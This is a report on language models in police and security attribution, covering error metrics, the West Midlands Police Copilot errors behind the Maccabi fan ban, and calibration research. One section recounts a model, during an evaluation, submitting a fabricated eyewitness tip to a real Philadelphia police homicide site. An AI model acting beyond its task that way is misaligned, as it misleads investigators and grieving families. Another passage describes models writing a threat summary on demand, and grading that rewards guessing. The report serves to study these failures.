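# Error rates and false accusations when investigators rely on language models

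## What investigators ask language models to do, and how errors are counted

In police work, intelligence and computer security, an attribution is a statement that a particular person, group or state is responsible for an act, a message or an account. Investigators have long based attributions on fingerprints, informants, handwriting and server logs. They have recently begun to also use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read case material and suggest who was responsible. Some of the resulting attributions are false accusations, meaning that they name someone who was not responsible, whether or not an arrest follows.

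### What a language model produces

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers set its internal numbers, often many billions of them, by training it on an enormous body of text. The program predicts the next word in that text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. To write, the program picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on sample conversations makes the program likely to follow a question with a useful reply.

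A language model generates likely text rather than looking up facts in a record, so it can produce a plausible sentence about a suspect's height whether or not the height was recorded. A database search would return the stored value or nothing. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of police use in England and Wales, gives an example from Hertfordshire, where the police tried out a tool that turned interviews into draft witness statements. One draft contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman during the interview. Witness statements often contain a sentence of that kind, so it was a likely continuation of the text, but the description was invented. Researchers call this a confabulation or hallucination.

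Many tools now fetch documents first and add them to the text that the model continues, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes confabulation rarer, but Calder and colleagues point out that the search may miss the right document or the model may still write something that the document does not support. The same question can also produce different answers on different days, since most systems choose words partly at random. An operator can switch off the randomness to make an answer repeatable, but the answer may still be wrong.

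### Five attribution tasks

The first task is naming the group behind a cyberattack. For example, after a hospital finds its files encrypted, an analyst might give a model the ransom note and server logs and ask which known group works this way. The benchmark *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests models on this sort of threat research, including profiling attackers. It scores each profile from 1 to 5 on how well details such as aliases, motives and tactics match an original article. If the article blamed the wrong group, a model has to blame the same group to get a top score for accuracy.

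Company security teams ask whether an employee is an insider threat, meaning someone with legitimate access who steals data or does damage, deliberately or carelessly. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated 51 days at a company and gave ten models the resulting logins, chat messages, emails and file transfers. A model might read that someone logged in at 1 a.m. from an unfamiliar device and sent a file to a private address. It then returns a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat.

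Investigators may ask a language model to link an anonymous account to a person using scattered remarks. For example, a forum user might never give a name but mention a city, a former employer and an unusual hobby over the years. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built an agent to do this, using a model that runs web searches by itself. The agent condenses the posts into a profile, searches for people who fit and compares the sources, then gives a name or declines to. Each profile cost the researchers between one and four dollars.

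Intelligence analysts use models to summarise what is known about a group, and a summary that calls the group dangerous can become an attribution. Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, invented an organisation, the CtrlZ Society, and gave eight models its supposed online traces. When the researchers suggested that the group was an emerging extremist organisation, all eight models rejected the idea. The researchers then requested a short intelligence summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat. At least four models produced one (the paper's text names four and its results table marks five). Because the prompt dictated the conclusion, the experiment does not measure how often models raise such alarms unasked. It does show that an analyst who already suspects a group can get a model to write a fluent document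 supporting that suspicion.

The last task is sorting tips from the public. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the US Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2025 inventory of AI systems, describes a language model that has handled web tips to Immigration and Customs Enforcement since May 2025. For each tip, the model writes a short summary in English, whatever the original language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. If a neighbour reports that a man on her street "brings in workers and keeps their papers", the model might recommend the human trafficking category. DHS rates the tool "not high-impact". According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the high-impact label applies to systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. With this tool, an analyst makes the decision,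 but the analyst sees the model's summary before the details of the tip, and the recommended category helps determine which tips get attention first.

### Where the tasks fall in a case

Calder and colleagues divide the criminal justice system of England and Wales into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and list 15 tasks that police could give to language models within about five years. One task is in community policing, five are in intelligence, eight are in investigation and one is in the charging decision. None of them is identifying the culprit. The closest are the more limited tasks of summarising reports, searching video for a person who fits a description, finding passages in witness statements that corroborate each other, and filling in risk assessment forms.

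Each of these can still push a case towards a particular person. A search for "person on a bicycle" returns some frames and leaves out others. A corroboration tool that overstates the agreement between two witnesses makes a weak case look strong. The study groups its 17 risks by where they arise: seven in a tool's outputs, three in its inputs, two in its evaluation and five in its engineering. It judges each risk by whether it could make a case go forward when it should stop, or the reverse. When a tool's error makes a case go forward against an innocent suspect, the result is a false accusation.

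### Lead, intelligence and evidence

The harm a wrong output does depends on how investigators use it. A lead directs an inquiry but is not itself proof. Garvie (2023), writing about face recognition, quotes the Michigan State Police form for reporting a possible match: it "is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest". Probable cause is the level of justification required for an arrest under US law.

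The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines intelligence in *Intelligence management* as information that has been evaluated and assessed for risk to produce insights police can act on. Evidence is material that a party presents in court to prove a fact, and the other side can challenge it there. Intelligence may never be challenged in court. It is not necessarily proof, as Police Professional's *Defining intelligence* notes, and the police may not have to disclose it to the defence.

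British police grade information before they rely on it. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* tells staff to mark the source as reliable, untested or not reliable, and to grade the information from A, for something the source knows first-hand, to E, for something staff suspect is false. A reliable source must be competent and have a record of giving true information. Sources can also be non-human, such as security cameras. A language model with no record on the task would therefore be an untested source, and staff should try to corroborate what it tells them before they act. Some intelligence also carries a condition that nobody may use it on its own as evidence or to support an arrest.

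The simplest way for a model's output to avoid this grading is for an officer to copy it into a report under her own name. According to the College of Policing's *Intelligence cycle* (2026), information from police officers and staff does not generally need this evaluation and is "usually deemed to be reliable", so the model's summary could be treated as reliable without being evaluated. The College also requires corroborating information to be independent and not come from the same original source. Two models that summarise the same social media posts therefore do not corroborate each other, even if their summaries agree.

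Later stages of a case may not catch a confabulated detail in a witness statement. The detail can pass into the case summary that the police write for prosecutors. If the defendant pleads guilty, there is no trial, and the prosecution may rely on that summary at sentencing. Calder and colleagues cite official figures that 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court, which hears more serious cases, end in a guilty plea. They present reliance on a flawed summary as a risk and do not report a case in which it happened. Warning labels alone do not stop errors from getting through. In its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union alleges that a Florida officer treated a face-recognition result as a near-certain identification.

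### The four outcomes

Counting errors requires knowing the truth. That may be impossible for a summary, because people disagree about what makes a summary good. When the output is a yes or no about a person, there are four possible outcomes. As an invented example, suppose a company has a model review 1,000 employees after a leak. Of these, 40 copied customer data and 960 did not. The model flags 80 people.

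| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied data | 32 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Did not copy data | 48 (false positives) | 912 (true negatives) | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The basic measures are all fractions from this table:

- The base rate is the share of culprits among everyone examined: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of culprits that the method finds: 32 of 40, or 80%.
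- The false positive rate is the share of innocent people that the method flags: 48 of 960, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are culprits: 32 of 80, or 40%.

People easily confuse the last two. An innocent employee has a 5% chance of appearing on the list, but a manager who picks a name from the list at random has a 60% chance of picking an innocent person. Both percentages describe the same 48 innocent people on the list, first as a share of all innocent employees and then as a share of everyone flagged. Precision also falls as the base rate of culprits falls, even if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same.

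Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 32 plus 912 out of 1,000, or 94.4%, which is lower than the 96% that a program would score by never flagging anybody. Accuracy also combines the two kinds of error. A score of 94.4% means 56 errors, and the number of false accusations among them could be anywhere from 16, if the model missed all 40 culprits, to 56, if it missed none.

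Researchers often report the F1 score instead, which combines precision and sensitivity (twice their product, divided by their sum). It does not count the innocent people whom a method correctly leaves alone, and it can hide large differences between models. In Flynt's test, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on their final verdicts. Each found the two culprits who counted towards the score and wrongly named one colleague, whose account an attacker had hijacked. But on records from before any wrongdoing began, DeepSeek flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees for a closer look, while Llama flagged 39. A security team that chose between the models by F1 score would not have seen this difference. The test covered only one simulated company, though, and models can easily tie on F1 when there are only two culprits to find.

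### Abstention and wrong names

A method can also abstain by answering "unknown" or "inconclusive". Suppose the model in the example abstains on its 30 least certain flags, which turn out to concern 2 culprits and 28 innocent people. It now flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly, so precision rises from 40% to 60% and sensitivity drops from 80% to 75%. Accuracy is 94.2% if the evaluator counts the 30 abstentions as failures and 97.1% if the evaluator leaves them out.

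Lermen and colleagues report a real example of this trade-off. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers and had their agent try to identify them. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained 86 times (the published counts add up to 337). Its precision was 90% and its sensitivity 67%. If the agent had guessed in those 86 cases and been wrong every time, its precision would have fallen to 67%.

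The two-by-two table fits this task less well, because naming the wrong person makes two errors at once, missing the true owner and accusing someone else. The researchers also already knew that every account's owner was on LinkedIn, which investigators often can't be sure of. A problem is called closed-set when the true source is certain to be among the candidates. In an open-set problem the source may be missing, and if it is, any name is a false accusation and the only right answer is to abstain.

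Researchers use "false positive" for different measures. Lermen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the likelihood of a wrong guess when the agent should have abstained. *The Quality Assessment of LLM in Digital Forensics*, by Costantini, Galvan and colleagues, proposes a way to grade models on synthetic evidence from an invented investment fraud. Its measure divides the number of irrelevant messages that a model wrongly marks as relevant by the number of all messages of that type, including relevant ones. If half the messages are relevant and the model wrongly marks a tenth of the rest, this measure is 5%, while the usual false positive rate is 10%.

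## Recorded cases of false machine-written claims reaching the police

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League. Maccabi's supporters could not attend because a safety advisory group, a local forum in which the council, the police and others advise on event safety, had decided to keep them out on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. Some of the information the police gave the group came from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that answers typed questions using a language model and web searches, and some of it was false.

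Two official inquiries have reconstructed most of what happened. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee published one as *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The other, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. Sir Andy Cooke wrote it as chief inspector of constabulary, the head of the body that inspects police forces in England and Wales.

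### From the video call to the ban

The police originally planned for away fans to attend. They knew the match was risky, partly because they had intelligence in September that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before it. On 1 October an officer held a video call with Dutch commanders about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. The officer typed up his handwritten notes as an email and then disposed of the notes. The email was the only remaining record of the call, and the inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told him. After the call and a review of official Dutch reports, the force changed its mind about admitting away fans.

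Officers briefed the advisory group on 7 October. The next day the gold commander, who sets the strategy for a police operation, recommended in writing that the group review whether away supporters should attend. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale".

The gold commander replied on 10 October. According to his letter, the Dutch had deployed 2,000 police, "people were thrown into the river" and the disorder was "well organised and targeted towards Muslim communities". The Home Affairs Committee writes that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search, but it does not specify which claims did. The figure of 2,000 may well have come from the video call, since the force's own records give it as the Dutch estimate. (The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200.)

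The force could easily have checked the claim about the river. It had reviewed official Dutch reports that describe nearly the reverse, with one Maccabi supporter ending up in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Whether Copilot or an officer made the mistake, the force could have corrected it before sending the letter, which falsely accused a group of people.

The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October. Cooke reviewed the recording of that day's police briefing and found that the officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, although the chair had the letter by then. The committee faults the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The group could have looked up the events in Amsterdam, which were on the public record.

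### The invented match

The ban caused an outcry, and the government made clear that it wanted other options explored. The group arranged to reconsider the ban on 24 October and asked the police to put their information in writing. Its chair wanted material that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

The silver commander, who turns the strategy into an operational plan, prepared a document dated 23 October. It stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. A member of the force later told the inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

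Checking a fixture list would have exposed the error. The force also had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the document's contents did not go through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the document. When a colleague passes on a Copilot answer, it can easily escape such checks because the police usually treat information from their own staff as reliable.

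The invented match entered the papers a week after the group had decided on the ban, so it cannot have influenced that decision, though it may have helped to keep the ban in place on 24 October. The chair received the claims about Amsterdam before the decision, but the ban might have happened without them. On 8 October, two days before the letter, the national football policing unit was already telling the Home Office that the working assumption was "no away fans". The committee does not date the Copilot query about Amsterdam, so it is unclear whether the answers helped to form the force's view or only supplied arguments for a view it already held. Both inquiries conclude that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief, affected the force's assessment.

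Cooke compared the force's written claims with what Dutch police told his inspectors and with official Dutch reports. The table shows seven of them.

| Claim in the October document | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never happened |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| Fans threw innocent members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
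| Fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver |
| Fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |

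Cooke's letter links only the West Ham match to Copilot, but the committee saw confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It does not list those claims. At least one of the errors seems to have been entirely human. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders recalled mentioning 5,000 officers during the video call, but as the number deployed in Paris for an Israeli national team match.

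### Two denials and a correction

In late November *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account. The force did not withdraw the account in response. On 1 December Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that he had no concern about what his officer had documented, and suggested that politicians had pressured the Dutch police to change their story.

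The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, was another possible check. He had read the force's information about Amsterdam in November and raised no concerns. On 1 December he quoted at length to the committee from an official Dutch report that contradicted the force, but in the same session he said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

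The committee also asked Guildford that day about the West Ham match. He attributed the claim to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter, that it did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. The committee understands that people within the force had by then disclosed the use of Copilot, but that nobody had told Guildford. It accepts that he did not intend to mislead it, but criticises him for not finding out where the claim came from in the five weeks between the hearings, after members had asked him specifically about AI.

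Guildford corrected the record in a letter on 12 January, 81 days after the date on the document. He had learned of the Copilot search while the force was responding to the inspectors.

Two days later, when Cooke's findings came out, the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). The force apologised, and Guildford retired. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC sees indications that the staff member, Guildford and a senior officer who played a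 lead role in compiling the document may have committed gross misconduct. It stressed that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In its final report, published that September, the inspectorate asks the College of Policing to update its intelligence guidance to cover AI, and chief constables to set up robust quality checks on intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI.

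### A false tip in Philadelphia

A police employee in Birmingham asked a model a question and the answer ended up in official papers, whereas police in Philadelphia received a false claim from a model without asking for it. On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic was running an exercise in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the city's police collect tips about open homicide cases. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model indicated on the form that it might have information about one of the murders. Sinkewicz (2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account in the headline *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*.

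The site's spam filter removed the tip before it could reach a detective, according to the Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), so the case shows little about how the police would have handled it. A spam filter looks for signs that a message is junk and does not check whether a witness was really at the scene. A similar tip with fewer of those signs might have reached a detective, who would have had to find out that the witness did not exist.

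Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The public learned of it on 9 October, when the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about their case, and the headline of the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

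Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for this tip, but a filter on someone else's website limited the impact, not anything Anthropic had put in place. A false witness account also does not necessarily accuse anyone, since a witness can describe a scene without naming a person. It can still mislead an inquiry, for instance by placing a stranger near a crime or contradicting an innocent person's alibi.

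### The Derbyshire allegations

The false claims in Birmingham and Philadelphia were mistakes. Investigators in Derbyshire are looking into a more serious allegation, that a police officer used AI to fabricate evidence. In June 2026, *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) relayed a BBC report that an officer of Derbyshire Constabulary was under criminal investigation, in what the BBC described as possibly the first case of its kind in Britain. The force had taken the officer off frontline duties, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026).

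The Danish journalist Thomsen (2026), citing Sky News in *Politibetjent efterforskes*, reported that the allegation concerns several cases and that police had arrested nobody at that stage. Prosecutors were already contacting defence lawyers and courts about cases that might be affected, according to *AI-jal készülhettek rendőrségi bizonyítékok Nagy-Britanniában*, PCWPlus.hu's Hungarian summary of a *Sunday Times* story.

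In October, the IOPC was reported to be investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an allegation that a detective, who may or may not be the same officer, used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. Neither allegation had led to a reported finding.

If an officer did ask a model to produce false evidence, the model wrote what its user wanted, so it did not confabulate in the usual sense. A more accurate model would not prevent this, and a more fluent one could make the forgery harder to spot. Letting Copilot make decisions would be a different failing, because the officer might have believed every answer, and the harm would depend on how many of the decisions were wrong. A single count of "AI errors in policing" that included all of these cases would combine honest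 mistakes, alleged crimes and misplaced trust.

None of these cases is a confirmed example of police suspecting or arresting a named person because of a language model's false output. The West Midlands claims were about a group of supporters, and the Philadelphia tip never reached a detective. Derbyshire could turn out to be an example, since defence lawyers are involved and their clients' cases may be affected, but nobody has yet shown that the evidence against any of those defendants was false. Wrongful arrests after face recognition are a separate matter because those programs compare images and do not write text.

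### Why known cases do not give an error rate

The small number of recorded cases does not show that such errors are rare. An error rate is the number of false outputs divided by the number of all outputs of the same kind, and incident reports contain neither number. They cover only the false outputs that somebody checked, recognised as false, traced to a model and made public, and nobody counts the outputs that were never checked.

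The same news coverage can be consistent with very different error rates, depending on what share of false answers becomes public. In an invented example, a country's police staff put 100,000 factual questions to language models in a year, and three false answers become public. If those are the only false answers, the error rate is 0.003%. If only one false answer in a thousand becomes public, there were 3,000 of them and the error rate is 3%.

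The cases that come to light are also unlikely to be typical. Anyone can check online whether a football match took place, but a false statement that a suspect often visits a certain street, or once used a certain nickname, is much harder to disprove, and the suspect may never see it. A parliamentary committee and a team of inspectors exposed the West Ham error, and they were looking at the papers only because the ban had become a national controversy. The same invented detail in an ordinary burglary file would not have received that scrutiny. In Philadelphia, the filter had already removed the tip, so the police would probably never have heard of it if Anthropic had not told them.

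People who discover a false statement may not learn that a model wrote it. West Midlands Police did not publicly connect the invented match to Copilot for more than two months, and the chief constable attributed it first to social media and then to Google. The match might have been attributed to a careless web search if a member of staff had not told the inspectors about Copilot. Forces that keep no record of staff prompts and the model's output will generally be unable to tell a model's error from a careless search.

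Later accounts of an incident can also contain errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news stories. Its entry on the Birmingham case, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, has a summary labelled as AI-generated. According to this summary, police used Copilot to draft a report containing false information, which led to the ban. But the report came a week after the ban, and the inquiries describe Copilot as a source of claims in the report, not as its author. The monitor classifies the case as one in which an AI malfunction "directly led to harm", partly because of the mistaken order of events.

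People make the same kinds of mistake when they report these cases. In its announcement, the IOPC said the briefing of 24 October had underpinned the decision to ban the fans, but the group had made that decision on 16 October. Jacques (2026) wrote in a trade press article, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, that Cooke had found that the chief constable himself used AI to compile the inaccurate intelligence. But Cooke's letter attributes the search only to the force, and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford did not know about it when he gave evidence in January. A dataset built from such accounts would record the wrong person using the tool and the wrong cause for the ban.

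It is also not obvious what to count. The monitor treats Birmingham as one incident, while Cooke numbers eight inaccuracies in the October document and describes another in the letter of 10 October. Determining how many of these came from Copilot requires evidence that the committee received in confidence, so the number of errors the model made is not on the public record, even though two official inquiries have examined the case.

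## Why a model confabulates, and what its stated confidence is worth

The match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police had an opponent and a date, as a real fixture would. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce plausible falsehoods like this partly because of the statistics of their training data and partly because of how developers grade them. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

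### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur across millions of documents, but birthdays follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes this as the difference between systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model can only learn by encountering them. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, nothing in it makes the true date more probable than any other.

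Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound. They consider a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random errors, and count a statement as classified "true" if the language model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the share of falsehoods a model generates is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also generate false ones.

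To estimate how many facts a model has never seen, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. Turing's estimate is that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species she has not yet seen. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula is:

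error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall. If s is 20%, E is 364 wrong dates and N is a billion, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point, leaving 19% minus δ.

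In the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, δ usually becomes small. Later training can make it large, and then the bound guarantees little. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that confabulation is inevitable. For example, a program never confabulates if it looks up answers in a database and writes "I don't know" when it finds none.

The people investigators ask about are often the hardest for a model to get right. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it, but a burglary suspect may appear in one local news story or not at all. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about others that the researchers had made up. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and confabulate about the real ones. The researchers suspect that a real but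 obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data for a model to attempt a guess. They did not test questions about private individuals, but models are probably also more likely to confabulate about someone with a small online footprint than about someone with none.

Putting the case file into the prompt helps with facts in the file, but a model may still make up missing details, as one did with the woman's height in Hertfordshire.

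### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way, and the tenth may give partial credit for abstaining. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

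This half of the argument is based on reasoning about incentives and a review of benchmarks. The paper does not measure how much confabulation the grading causes. Other researchers have since shown that changing the reward changes how often a model abstains.

### A penalty for naming the wrong person

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability q of being right, its average score for answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (q − t)/(1 − t). This is above zero only when q is greater than t, so answering raises the model's average score only when it is more than t confident.

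Suppose an investigator asks a model to name the person who leaked a document. The model loses 9 points for a wrong name at t = 0.9 and 99 points at t = 0.99. The table shows the average score for naming the most likely suspect.

| Probability that the name is right | Ordinary grading | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.85 | −0.50 | −14.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 99.5% | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

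Under ordinary grading, a model always expects a higher score from naming someone than from abstaining. With a confidence threshold t, a model that is 95% sure of a suspect should name them at t = 0.9 and abstain at t = 0.99. Choosing t means deciding how bad a false accusation is. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so one wrong name cancels out nine right ones. That may be acceptable for deciding whose logs to read next, but not for deciding whom to arrest.

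If the probabilities are accurate, at most one name in ten is wrong at t = 0.9, and at most one in a hundred at t = 0.99. But a model's probabilities are often inaccurate, and getting a model to follow the threshold has been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. The training algorithm generated a group of answers to each question and rescaled their rewards by how widely the rewards varied. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so after rescaling, a penalty of 9 had the same effect as a penalty of 1.

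He and colleagues removed that step. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a small model with four billion parameters abstained rose from 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but at 0.9 about 19% of its answers were still wrong, nearly twice the 10% that the threshold allows. The training used no threshold above 0.9. An investigator who types "only name someone if you are 99% sure" therefore can't assume that 99% of the names will be right.

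### Calibration, and two ways to score it

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A model that names culprits is well calibrated if 90% of the names it gives with 90% confidence are right.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. An evaluator groups the answers by confidence and, for each group, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. For the Brier score, the evaluator takes the confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all answers. Lower is better for both measures.

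As an invented example, three models each name a culprit in ten solved cases, and each is right six times.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% in five cases (3 right), 60% in five cases (3 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | 60% in all ten cases (6 right) | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% in six cases (all right), 10% in four cases (all wrong) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Model A's 90% group has a gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and its 60% group has none. Each group holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the three right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each. At 60%, the three right answers contribute 0.16 each and the two wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.85, or 0.285 per case.

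Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which names to trust. Model C has a worse ECE, but its confidence completely separates the right names from the wrong ones, and the Brier score reflects this. A vendor that reports only the ECE could therefore be selling a model like B.

### Three signals of certainty

An investigator can ask the model how sure it is. Software can also read the probabilities the model computed for its words, or run the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable. A model's word probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Most users see only the model's text, not its word probabilities.

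A model's stated confidence is generated text, so it can write "95% confident" because such phrases are common in reports. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, models are often systematically overconfident, and reinforcement learning can make this worse. Small models do especially badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. It also cites research suggesting that the internal signal that tracks whether an answer is right is largely separate from the signal that produces the stated confidence.

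A model's word probabilities start out as a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, and less closely afterwards. Intelligence summaries, however, are free-form text, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that in such text the probabilities stray far from accuracy, and that commercial products may not reveal them. *Certainty robustness* (2026) also points out that a high probability does not make a sentence true.

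Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared all three signals on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. The ECE was 0.30 for agreement across runs, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. An average of the three rankings did much better, at 0.13, but this result also comes from only 50 questions. Studies disagree about which signal is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the signals' ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

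Good calibration on one kind of question does not guarantee it on another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that special training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of an agreement-based signal from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, still nearly twice the error on familiar ones. None of these studies used case files, so a model's confidence in naming a suspect needs its own test.

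### Why repeated runs agree on the same error

Ding also had 53 graduate students put questions to models 50 times each. On the science questions, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave consistent answers less often and was slightly more accurate. In a smaller test Ding ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

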